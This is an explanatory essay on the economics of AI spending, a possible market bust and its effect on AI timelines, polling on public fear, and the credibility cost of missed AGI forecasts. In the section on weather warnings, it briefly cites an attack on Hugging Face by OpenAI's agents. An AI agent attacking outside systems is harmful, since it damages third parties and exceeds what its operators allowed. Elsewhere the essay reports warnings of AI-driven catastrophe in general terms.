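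So far his trend has held up surprisingly well. If revenue grows by 47% in the fourth quarter, as it did in the third, it will come to about $25 billion, an annual rate of $100 billion. But reaching an annual rate of $1 trillion one year after that would take growth of 78% every quarter. At 47% a quarter, the annual rate would reach about $470 billion, and a company with a $1 trillion bill would go bankrupt even though its revenue had more than quadrupled in a year.

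Amodei had a hunch that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was one or two years away, but he was less sure how long it would then take to bring in trillions of dollars in revenue. He thought that could take another year or two, or perhaps as many as five. A company could therefore predict the arrival of TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI) correctly and still go bankrupt while hospitals and banks worked out how to use it. A company could also do well despite missing its AGI date by years, if customers kept buying its existing products.

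The dates for transformative AI matter more for spending later in the decade. Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this would roughly triple each year, to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion in 2029. Patel put all human wages at about $50 trillion a year, so customers would have to spend the equivalent of 6% to 9% of the world's wages on AI. Coding assistants won't bring in that much, so AI would also have to do a large share of the work in jobs other than programming.

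Few of those 2029 data centres have been contracted yet, let alone built. Companies can build fewer if revenue disappoints, and Amodei said Anthropic had deliberately bought less capacity than the tenfold trend would justify. Whoever signs the last contracts before growth slows faces the greatest risk.

### The market falls of autumn 2026

American stocks fell sharply on Friday 20 November, according to The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year*. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed more than 10% below its record of 6 October. The Nasdaq, which depends more on technology companies, fell 5.3% that day, and Nvidia fell 14%. Companies in the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value over the week.

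The following week was Wall Street's best in more than a year, as Troise reported in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). AI shares fell again on 4 December, with Nvidia down about 8% and CoreWeave 12%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Even so, the S&P 500 finished that day up 6.6% for the year and the Nasdaq up 4.1%, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026). The Nasdaq was also about 7% above its 20 November close. These are large movements for two weeks, but far smaller than the 78% the Nasdaq lost after March 2000.

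No missed date for AGI set off the falls. In November investors worried that share prices and spending were too high. Nvidia had a scandal over advanced chips that ended up in China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job because of it. Candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction had also just won elections.

The trigger on 4 December was closer to a broken promise, though the promise concerned revenue. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. OpenAI projects this figure from recent use, so it is higher than four times its quarterly revenue. People familiar with the matter mostly blamed the lukewarm reception of GPT-6.2. The report also hurt SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, whose shares had been up 15% in Tokyo that day but finished down 7%.

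Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling shares at $83 each in the largest public offering ever. The shares reached $115.10 on the first day, valuing the company at over $2 trillion, but closed at $88.91 on the second and soon fell below $83. By 3 December they had risen to about $120, 45% above the offer price. Anthropic keeps the $81 billion it raised whatever happens to the shares, although a low price would make it more expensive to raise money again. OpenAI has no such proceeds yet because it plans to go public in 2027, and it recently reduced both the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was asking for.

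### What the Bank of England is worried about

Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey said on 9 November that AI investment threatens financial stability if profits arrive late, if markets overvalue the returns or if the public loses trust (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026).

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank fears that losses could spread because the same investors own AI shares, lend to data centres and trade government bonds. For example, a hedge fund that loses money on Nvidia may have to sell British government debt to repay its own loans.

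In July the Bank had estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce Britain's GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). Reporter.gr's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας* reports that about 36% of the damage would come through share prices and nearly half through bond markets. The estimate describes a hypothetical case and is not a forecast, but it shows that the harm could reach people who have never bought AI shares.

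Two smaller shocks have so far done little damage outside the stock market. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reports that AI shares fell in July and that investors made the fall worse by selling to repay loans, but that core markets were unaffected. The Bank of England found that spillovers in November were also limited. It warned in September that AI shares could still fall more sharply than they did in July, and it expects AI companies to need even more finance in 2027.

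### Railways and optical fibre

Investors have overpaid for a useful technology before. In Britain in the 1840s, people bought railway shares by paying about a tenth of the price up front and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it. From 1845 to 1847, Parliament authorised over 8,000 miles of new line. As building costs rose, companies demanded the rest, and many shareholders had to sell other assets to pay. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850.

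Companies never built about a third of the authorised lines. But the British network grew from about 2,400 miles to about 6,000 in those five years, and passengers used it for more than a century afterwards. The shareholders paid for most of a national railway system and got a poor return.

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is a closer match, because companies misjudged a growth rate. People at WorldCom, a large American carrier, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over two years, the claimed rate multiplies traffic by about 157 and the real one by four. A company that laid enough cable for a 157-fold increase would have waited more than seven years for traffic to reach that level.

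In 2002, most of the new fibre lay unused, and WorldCom, which had also been faking its profits, filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Equipment makers suffered too. Lucent had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees to buy its products, and many of those customers failed. Meanwhile, the share of American adults with broadband at home rose from about 3% in 2000 to over 60% in 2010. Companies such as YouTube, founded in 2005, benefited from capacity that bankrupt carriers had paid for.

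Chips wouldn't survive a long slump as well as fibre did. A glass fibre works for decades, and new equipment at each end can make it carry more data. An AI chip is out of date within about five years, so chips installed in a data centre in 2027 wouldn't be much use in 2034. The building and its power supply would still be useful, and those take longest to replace. If the slump lasted only a year or two, the surviving companies could buy nearly new chips at a large discount.

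### Compared with the 1980s

| | 1980s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Government programmes, corporate backers and start-up investors | Very profitable technology companies, increasingly with borrowed money |
| Paying customers | Companies trying out expert systems, very few of which went into regular use | Thousands of large business customers and about 100 million ChatGPT subscribers |
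| Promise most of the money depends on | Rules collected from experts will work in ordinary companies | More computing power will keep producing AI that customers pay more for |

AI has stronger funders now than in 1987, when one new official at DARPA could cut a large part of the field's income. No single person could do that today, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft would each have to lose confidence in AI, and all three sell it to their own customers.

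The customers are more committed too. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. Existing customers had increased their spending about ninefold.

Customers can spend more each year without making more money, as McKinsey's flat profit figures suggest. Managers paying nine times as much as last year will eventually want to know what they are getting for it, and Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that some already demand clearer returns.

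Today's position is worse than that of the 1980s in one respect, because nearly all the money depends on the belief that more computing power will lead to more revenue. In 2026 the AI companies, cloud companies, chip makers and lenders all share that belief. If investors stopped believing it, they would want to sell shares in all of them at once. AI-related companies now make up about half the value of the S&P 500, compared with a quarter in 2022. The 1980s industry was small and varied enough that Neuron Data could do well while Symbolics collapsed.

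### Why a crash might not bring a winter

The best argument against another AI winter is that the products would still sell if AI stopped improving. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, which leaves a profit of $2 billion after training costs. The company loses money anyway because it is already spending $10 billion training the next model. If investors refused to fund the next model, the company could skip it and keep operating on revenue from its existing customers.

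Patel objected that a company that stopped training would keep its customers for about two months, until a rival released something better. He is right about a company that stops alone, but in a general crash its rivals would run out of money too, and a lead would matter less. Google, however, could go on training models with its advertising profits, so OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't count on all their rivals stopping.

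OpenAI's accounts for 2025 give the argument some support. Jacobs reports revenue of $13.07 billion, research and development costs of $19.18 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Without research, OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion, which is less than a third of what it spent on sales and marketing, so it could probably have broken even by cutting both research and marketing. Anthropic is in better shape, since it roughly breaks even while paying for research.

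The size of the boom is another reason to doubt that a crash would cause a winter. If the four largest hyperscalers halved their investment, they would still spend about $365 billion a year, not far below what they spent in 2025, which nobody considered a winter. Chip makers and lenders would suffer badly, but AI researchers would have more computing power than they had when they trained GPT-5. A winter would also require interest in AI to fall, and businesses seem unlikely to give up software that already writes most of the leading laboratories' code.

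A crash that ruins some AI investors seems quite possible in the next three years, but a two-decade slump like the one after 1987 seems unlikely. Debt is the weak point in this argument. The railway companies and telecoms carriers also had real customers, and their investors still lost money. Lenders who lose a few hundred billion dollars on data centres may refuse to finance good ones for years.

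### How a bust would change the dates

A shortage of customers could speed up research at first. In Amodei's model of the industry, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing power, half for research and half for serving customers, which brings in $150 billion. If demand is 30% lower than expected, serving customers takes only $35 billion of computing power and brings in $105 billion, so profit falls from $50 billion to $5 billion. But the company has already paid for the chips, so research gets $65 billion of computing power instead of $50 billion. That makes software progress about 12% faster by Greenblatt's formula, in which progress scales with computing power raised to an exponent of 0.45.

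This year's revenue pays for next year's chips, which Amodei gave as the reason no company spends all its computing power on research. A company that did would have no revenue, so it couldn't raise money or sign contracts for more capacity. Suppliers could also fail. Shetti and Basil, in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*, report a warning in Anthropic's filing that some of its suppliers depend on outside finance. If that finance became unavailable or more expensive, capacity that Anthropic has already contracted for could arrive late, cost more or never arrive.

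The same formula gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is two years away if computing power for research triples every year, as Amodei expects for the industry as a whole. A bust then freezes that computing power for one year before it starts tripling annually again. During that year, software progress gradually slows to 61% of the planned pace, and it remains there because the company stays a year behind on chips. If nothing else changes, the SAR arrives almost exactly a year late.

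The real delay could be shorter if the company moved chips from customers to research, bought more cheaply from a bankrupt competitor, or got more out of each experiment. It could be longer because a spending freeze would slow the final training runs as well as the experiments, and a frightened board might dismiss researchers. A freeze of two or three years would do much more damage than a one-year freeze.

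A bust would also take time to have an effect. Anthropic usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if investors lost faith in the summer of 2027, many of the chips for 2028 would already be on order. Such a bust would come too late to stop a SAR in 2027, which Lifland and colleagues consider likely. It would threaten the milestones that forecasters place in 2029 and the early 2030s, which depend on data centres that nobody has paid for yet. If disappointment in 2027 keeps companies from building them, the predictions for 2029 become more likely to fail too.

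## Public backlash and the credibility of warnings

If transformative AI doesn't arrive by the predicted date, the people who warned about it could lose credibility, and investors could lose money. The missed date could also feed a public backlash, with people turning against AI either because it disappoints them or because it works and frightens them. Disappointed people stop paying for AI and see little need for new laws, because they don't expect such limited systems to do much harm. Frightened people want laws, and some will try to stop the data centres. In the United States in late 2026, polls show a lot of fear and little sign of disappointment.

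### What Americans are worried about

The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. People who felt let down by AI's progress would presumably say it was too slow.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority said in March that AI was developing faster than they had expected. In a YouGov poll for The Economist, 51% said the same, according to TechRadar. About half of the public, then, have seen AI outpace their expectations, whereas disillusionment comes when AI falls short of them.

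Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys, excluding polls that anyone can sign up for, since their results can be badly wrong. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the margin depended on which answers people could choose. Pew offered a middle option, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society, and 57% said bad and 42% said good. Many people in both parties are worried, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited.

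The Foundation for American Innovation found voters more evenly split, with 42% expecting AI to be more helpful in future and 39% more harmful. But its respondents also thought by huge margins that AI was transforming life, so even the more hopeful voters don't think it unimportant.

In the most quoted poll result, 73% told Quinnipiac in September that they were concerned about future AI threatening human survival. That figure combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac asked only whether AI "could potentially" be such a threat, and a person can be somewhat concerned about something she thinks very unlikely. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, when Ipsos asked people to rate particular risks, 33% called human extinction a high risk. That is still a large share of adults, but it is smaller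 than the 65% who gave that rating to the loss of many jobs and the 73% who gave it to AI hacking into secure computers.

It is less clear that improvements in AI have made people more afraid. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, but most of the rise among people over thirty came in the first two years. Gallup's surveys with Bentley University fit this explanation better. Attitudes improved for two years, and then the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in one year, as Semafor reports.

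Most of these worries have little to do with anyone's date for AGI. In a Pew survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years. Someone who fears for jobs in 2040 has no reason to relax when a forecast for 2027 fails. People also worry more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). A missed date would probably affect officials, journalists and investors, who have followed the forecasts, more than the general public.

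### Reactions to GPT-5 and the revised forecasts

The disappointment over GPT-5 in August 2025 showed how some officials might react. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) quotes a longer text in which he argued that those narratives predicted one model would improve itself and leave its rivals behind, whereas the leading models were close together and kept overtaking each other. He added that this could change. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan went further and said the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong".

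*AI 2027*, the best-known of the takeoff narratives, had put the takeoff two years later, so no result in August 2025 could have refuted it. Sacks and Krishnan dismissed the warnings well before that date, because one product was a letdown and rival models were close in performance. Forecasters who had never named a date might have been dismissed too.

Sacks later made arguments that did not depend on a missed forecast. In November he blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Fortune (2025), and in January he equated calls for more safety measures with giving up the race for AI dominance, according to Fortune (2026). A missed forecast is a convenient argument for an opponent this committed, but he would hold the same view without it.

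For an *MIT Technology Review* article late that year, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, on his site Obsolete, carries the article's opening. Most of them said their timelines had grown slightly longer. They were relieved to have more time, but afraid that Washington was overreacting to what they saw as a short-term failure to live up to the hype. Any political damage from the disappointment did not stop California's governor from signing SB 53, the first major American AI safety law, within eight weeks of GPT-5's launch.

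In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for automated coding and superintelligence later, newspapers described them as forecasts of doom. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and The Independent wrote of a revised "doom timeline". The Irish Examiner also noted that the update didn't estimate when AI would destroy humanity, treating one ending of the *AI 2027* story as if it had been a forecast.

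Sarma and colleagues treat the same revision as a healthy sign that forecasters respond to evidence. They are right, but honest updating still looks bad in headlines. By November Kokotajlo had returned to a forecast of 2027, and someone who had read only the headlines could reasonably have thought he was guessing.

### The argument about crying wolf

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Lovely that very early dates were setting up AI safety advocates for a boy-who-cried-wolf moment. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, she expects people to say nobody should listen to the forecasters again. She thinks this would be unfair to anyone who gave that date only a modest probability, and she expects the backlash to also hurt colleagues who never gave an early date.

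Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expressed a related worry in *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025). He thought powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidency, and he wanted to be more open about this. But he had so far recommended only policies that were useful on both short and long timelines, and he was uneasy about proposing any that depended on powerful AI arriving soon.

The loss of credibility would matter most if dangerous AI arrived a few years later than forecast. If it came in 2035, a warning in 2034 would be correct, but officials who had watched the predicted dates of 2027 and 2029 pass might ignore it. This argument assumes that people treat a forecast as a promise and that a missed forecast lowers their trust for years. Nobody has tested this for AI, but researchers have studied it in other fields.

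### Evidence from weather warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, adjusting for other differences such as the tornado's strength. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. This is strong evidence because it counts casualties instead of opinions, though it doesn't show directly that victims ignored warnings.

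A later survey of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, found no such effect. The false-alarm rate in a county did not predict whether residents said they would take shelter, and their beliefs about the rate did not correlate with the actual rate. People may act differently during a real warning than they say they would, so the casualty figures deserve more weight.

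The most useful study for AI forecasters is Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). In their experiment, participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. Salting cost much less than leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night. Participants received advice from a computer, and the rate of false alarms varied between groups. Both very high and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, while a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Participants were more likely to follow the advice and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

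This suggests that AI forecasters should state probabilities and worry less about an occasional miss. But weather services issue thousands of warnings, and everybody knows that tornadoes exist. No one has seen an AI catastrophe, although the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July gave the warnings some support. Sheltering from a tornado also takes only half an hour, while a pause in AI development could cost companies billions of dollars. People will probably forgive a false alarm more easily if they gave up little because of it.

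### What groups do when the date passes

Credibility also depends on how the people who gave the warning behave afterwards. Critics who compare AI forecasters to a doomsday cult usually have in mind *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The three researchers sent observers into a small group near Chicago that expected a great flood on 21 December 1954. They reported that when no flood came, the believers kept their faith and began looking for converts.

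Thomas Kelly discredited that account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025). He used newly opened archives to show that the group had been recruiting long before the date and soon broke up after it. The researchers had also interfered in the events they described.

Jehovah's Witnesses are a better-documented case. Their publications encouraged hopes that the world's present order might end in 1975. Baptisms fell from about 295,000 that year to about 124,000 in 1977, but the movement later started growing again and is now several times as large as it was then. A missed date can hurt recruitment for years without destroying an organisation. AI forecasters have an advantage over both groups because they published probabilities and changed them in public before the date arrived.

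### What a miss should cost

Suppose an official finds a forecaster and a sceptic equally credible. The forecaster gives a 40% chance of superhuman AI by a certain date, and the sceptic gives 5%. If the date passes without superhuman AI, the official's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 39% by Bayes' rule. But if she remembers the forecast as a 95% chance, her confidence falls to 5%, and most of that drop comes from misremembering the forecast. Forecasters can't blame faulty memory indefinitely, though, because after three separate misses at 40%, her confidence should be down to 20% even if she remembers every number correctly.

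Keeping quiet has a cost as well. Let p be the chance that AI arrives by the date, V the good a warning does if it arrives, and C the harm from lost credibility if it doesn't. A public warning is worth giving when

p × V > (1 − p) × C.

If transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving by the predicted date, a warning is justified only if the good it does when right is more than 1.5 times the harm it does when wrong. At 8%, roughly the upper end of what the LEAP experts' answers imply for 2029, the good has to be more than 11.5 times the harm. So people who disagree about whether to warn may disagree only about the date. If the good includes preventing a catastrophe, even 11.5 times is not hard to reach, but that reasoning would justify warning about almost anything, and later warnings would do less good than the first.

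Warnings can also be made without dates. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case for AI safety "isn't about imminence". In her first Substack post, Toner pointed out how far the debate had moved. In 2016, somebody took 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had just over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Now even people with "long" timelines often expect it within about twenty years. She told Lovely that if AGI were possible within even thirty years, many people should be working on the problem. But an undated warning gives busy officials no reason to act this year.

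### The alarm of November 2026

Since METR's study of Anthropic, prominent people have been giving very near dates, and Mother Jones collected several of their statements. Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

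The six-month period in Christiano's warning ends in May 2027. If nothing terrible has happened by then, fair readers will recognize that he claimed only a "reasonable chance", but headline writers probably won't. Mother Jones points out that even within AI safety, most people expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. When the date passes, the public may not distinguish his warning from theirs.

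The evidence is also hard to defend in public, because Anthropic withheld the most important parts. METR has disclosed that one co-author of the study received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. It now requires staff in that position to step aside. On 18 November, OpenAI published richer data about its own research and, on a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in the pace at which its models improve. If the sceptics are right, critics will ask why so many people raised the alarm over evidence they couldn't show.

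If the people warning about AI are right, waiting for better evidence could use up most of the time left to act. But if their warnings lead to a slowdown that works, 2027 could pass quietly and they could look foolish, because a successful precaution can look the same afterwards as an unnecessary one. Something like this happened with the Y2K bug, a flaw that made many computers misread the year 2000. American companies and agencies spent about $100 billion on repairs, very little broke, and many people decided the danger had been a hoax. The doubters had a point, because some countries that prepared much less also had few problems.

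### Policies that don't depend on the date

Governments can avoid some of this by choosing measures that will be useful whenever transformative AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues consider technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international coordination worth having on any timeline. In their view, strict near-term safety requirements assume that transformative AI will arrive soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes that it won't.

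| Policy | If transformative AI arrives by 2029 | If it arrives after 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing and government experts | Essential, if they are ready in time | Useful for the AI that exists meanwhile |
| Better security against theft of models | Essential | Useful, though it slows some work |
| Stronger unemployment insurance and retraining | Useful, but probably incomplete | Useful |
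| A halt of a year or two in frontier training | Could prevent a catastrophe | Delays benefits and costs credibility |
| Waiting for job losses before preparing | Leaves workers unprotected | Cheap, and allows a better-informed response |

Even precautions that seem to demand little have drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, and may discourage research, a loss nobody will be able to measure. They also concede that on the shortest timelines many of their recommendations would come too late.

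The measures that make sense on any timeline are also popular. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's September release, found that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News found that very few people want to stop AI completely and most would rather slow it down.

More expensive measures could depend on what AI can do rather than on a date. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments rethink plans based on long timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Neither has clearly happened. METR's latest time horizon is about one work week, and by Anthropic's own count, Claude led only about a quarter of the company's research and development in August. At METR's latest doubling time, the horizon would reach two weeks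 around the end of 2026, so governments may have to decide very soon whether two weeks counts as "several weeks".

If a law took effect only when AI passed such a test, a wrong forecast would do little harm to the economy and would hurt the forecaster's reputation less. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers, because experts argue about what a threshold means even as AI crosses it, and AI has already crossed several without much change in policy. Tests inside companies could also come too late if AI went from automating research to surpassing every expert within months. Lawmakers could allow for that by setting a low threshold and requiring a decision, rather than a halt, when AI reaches it.
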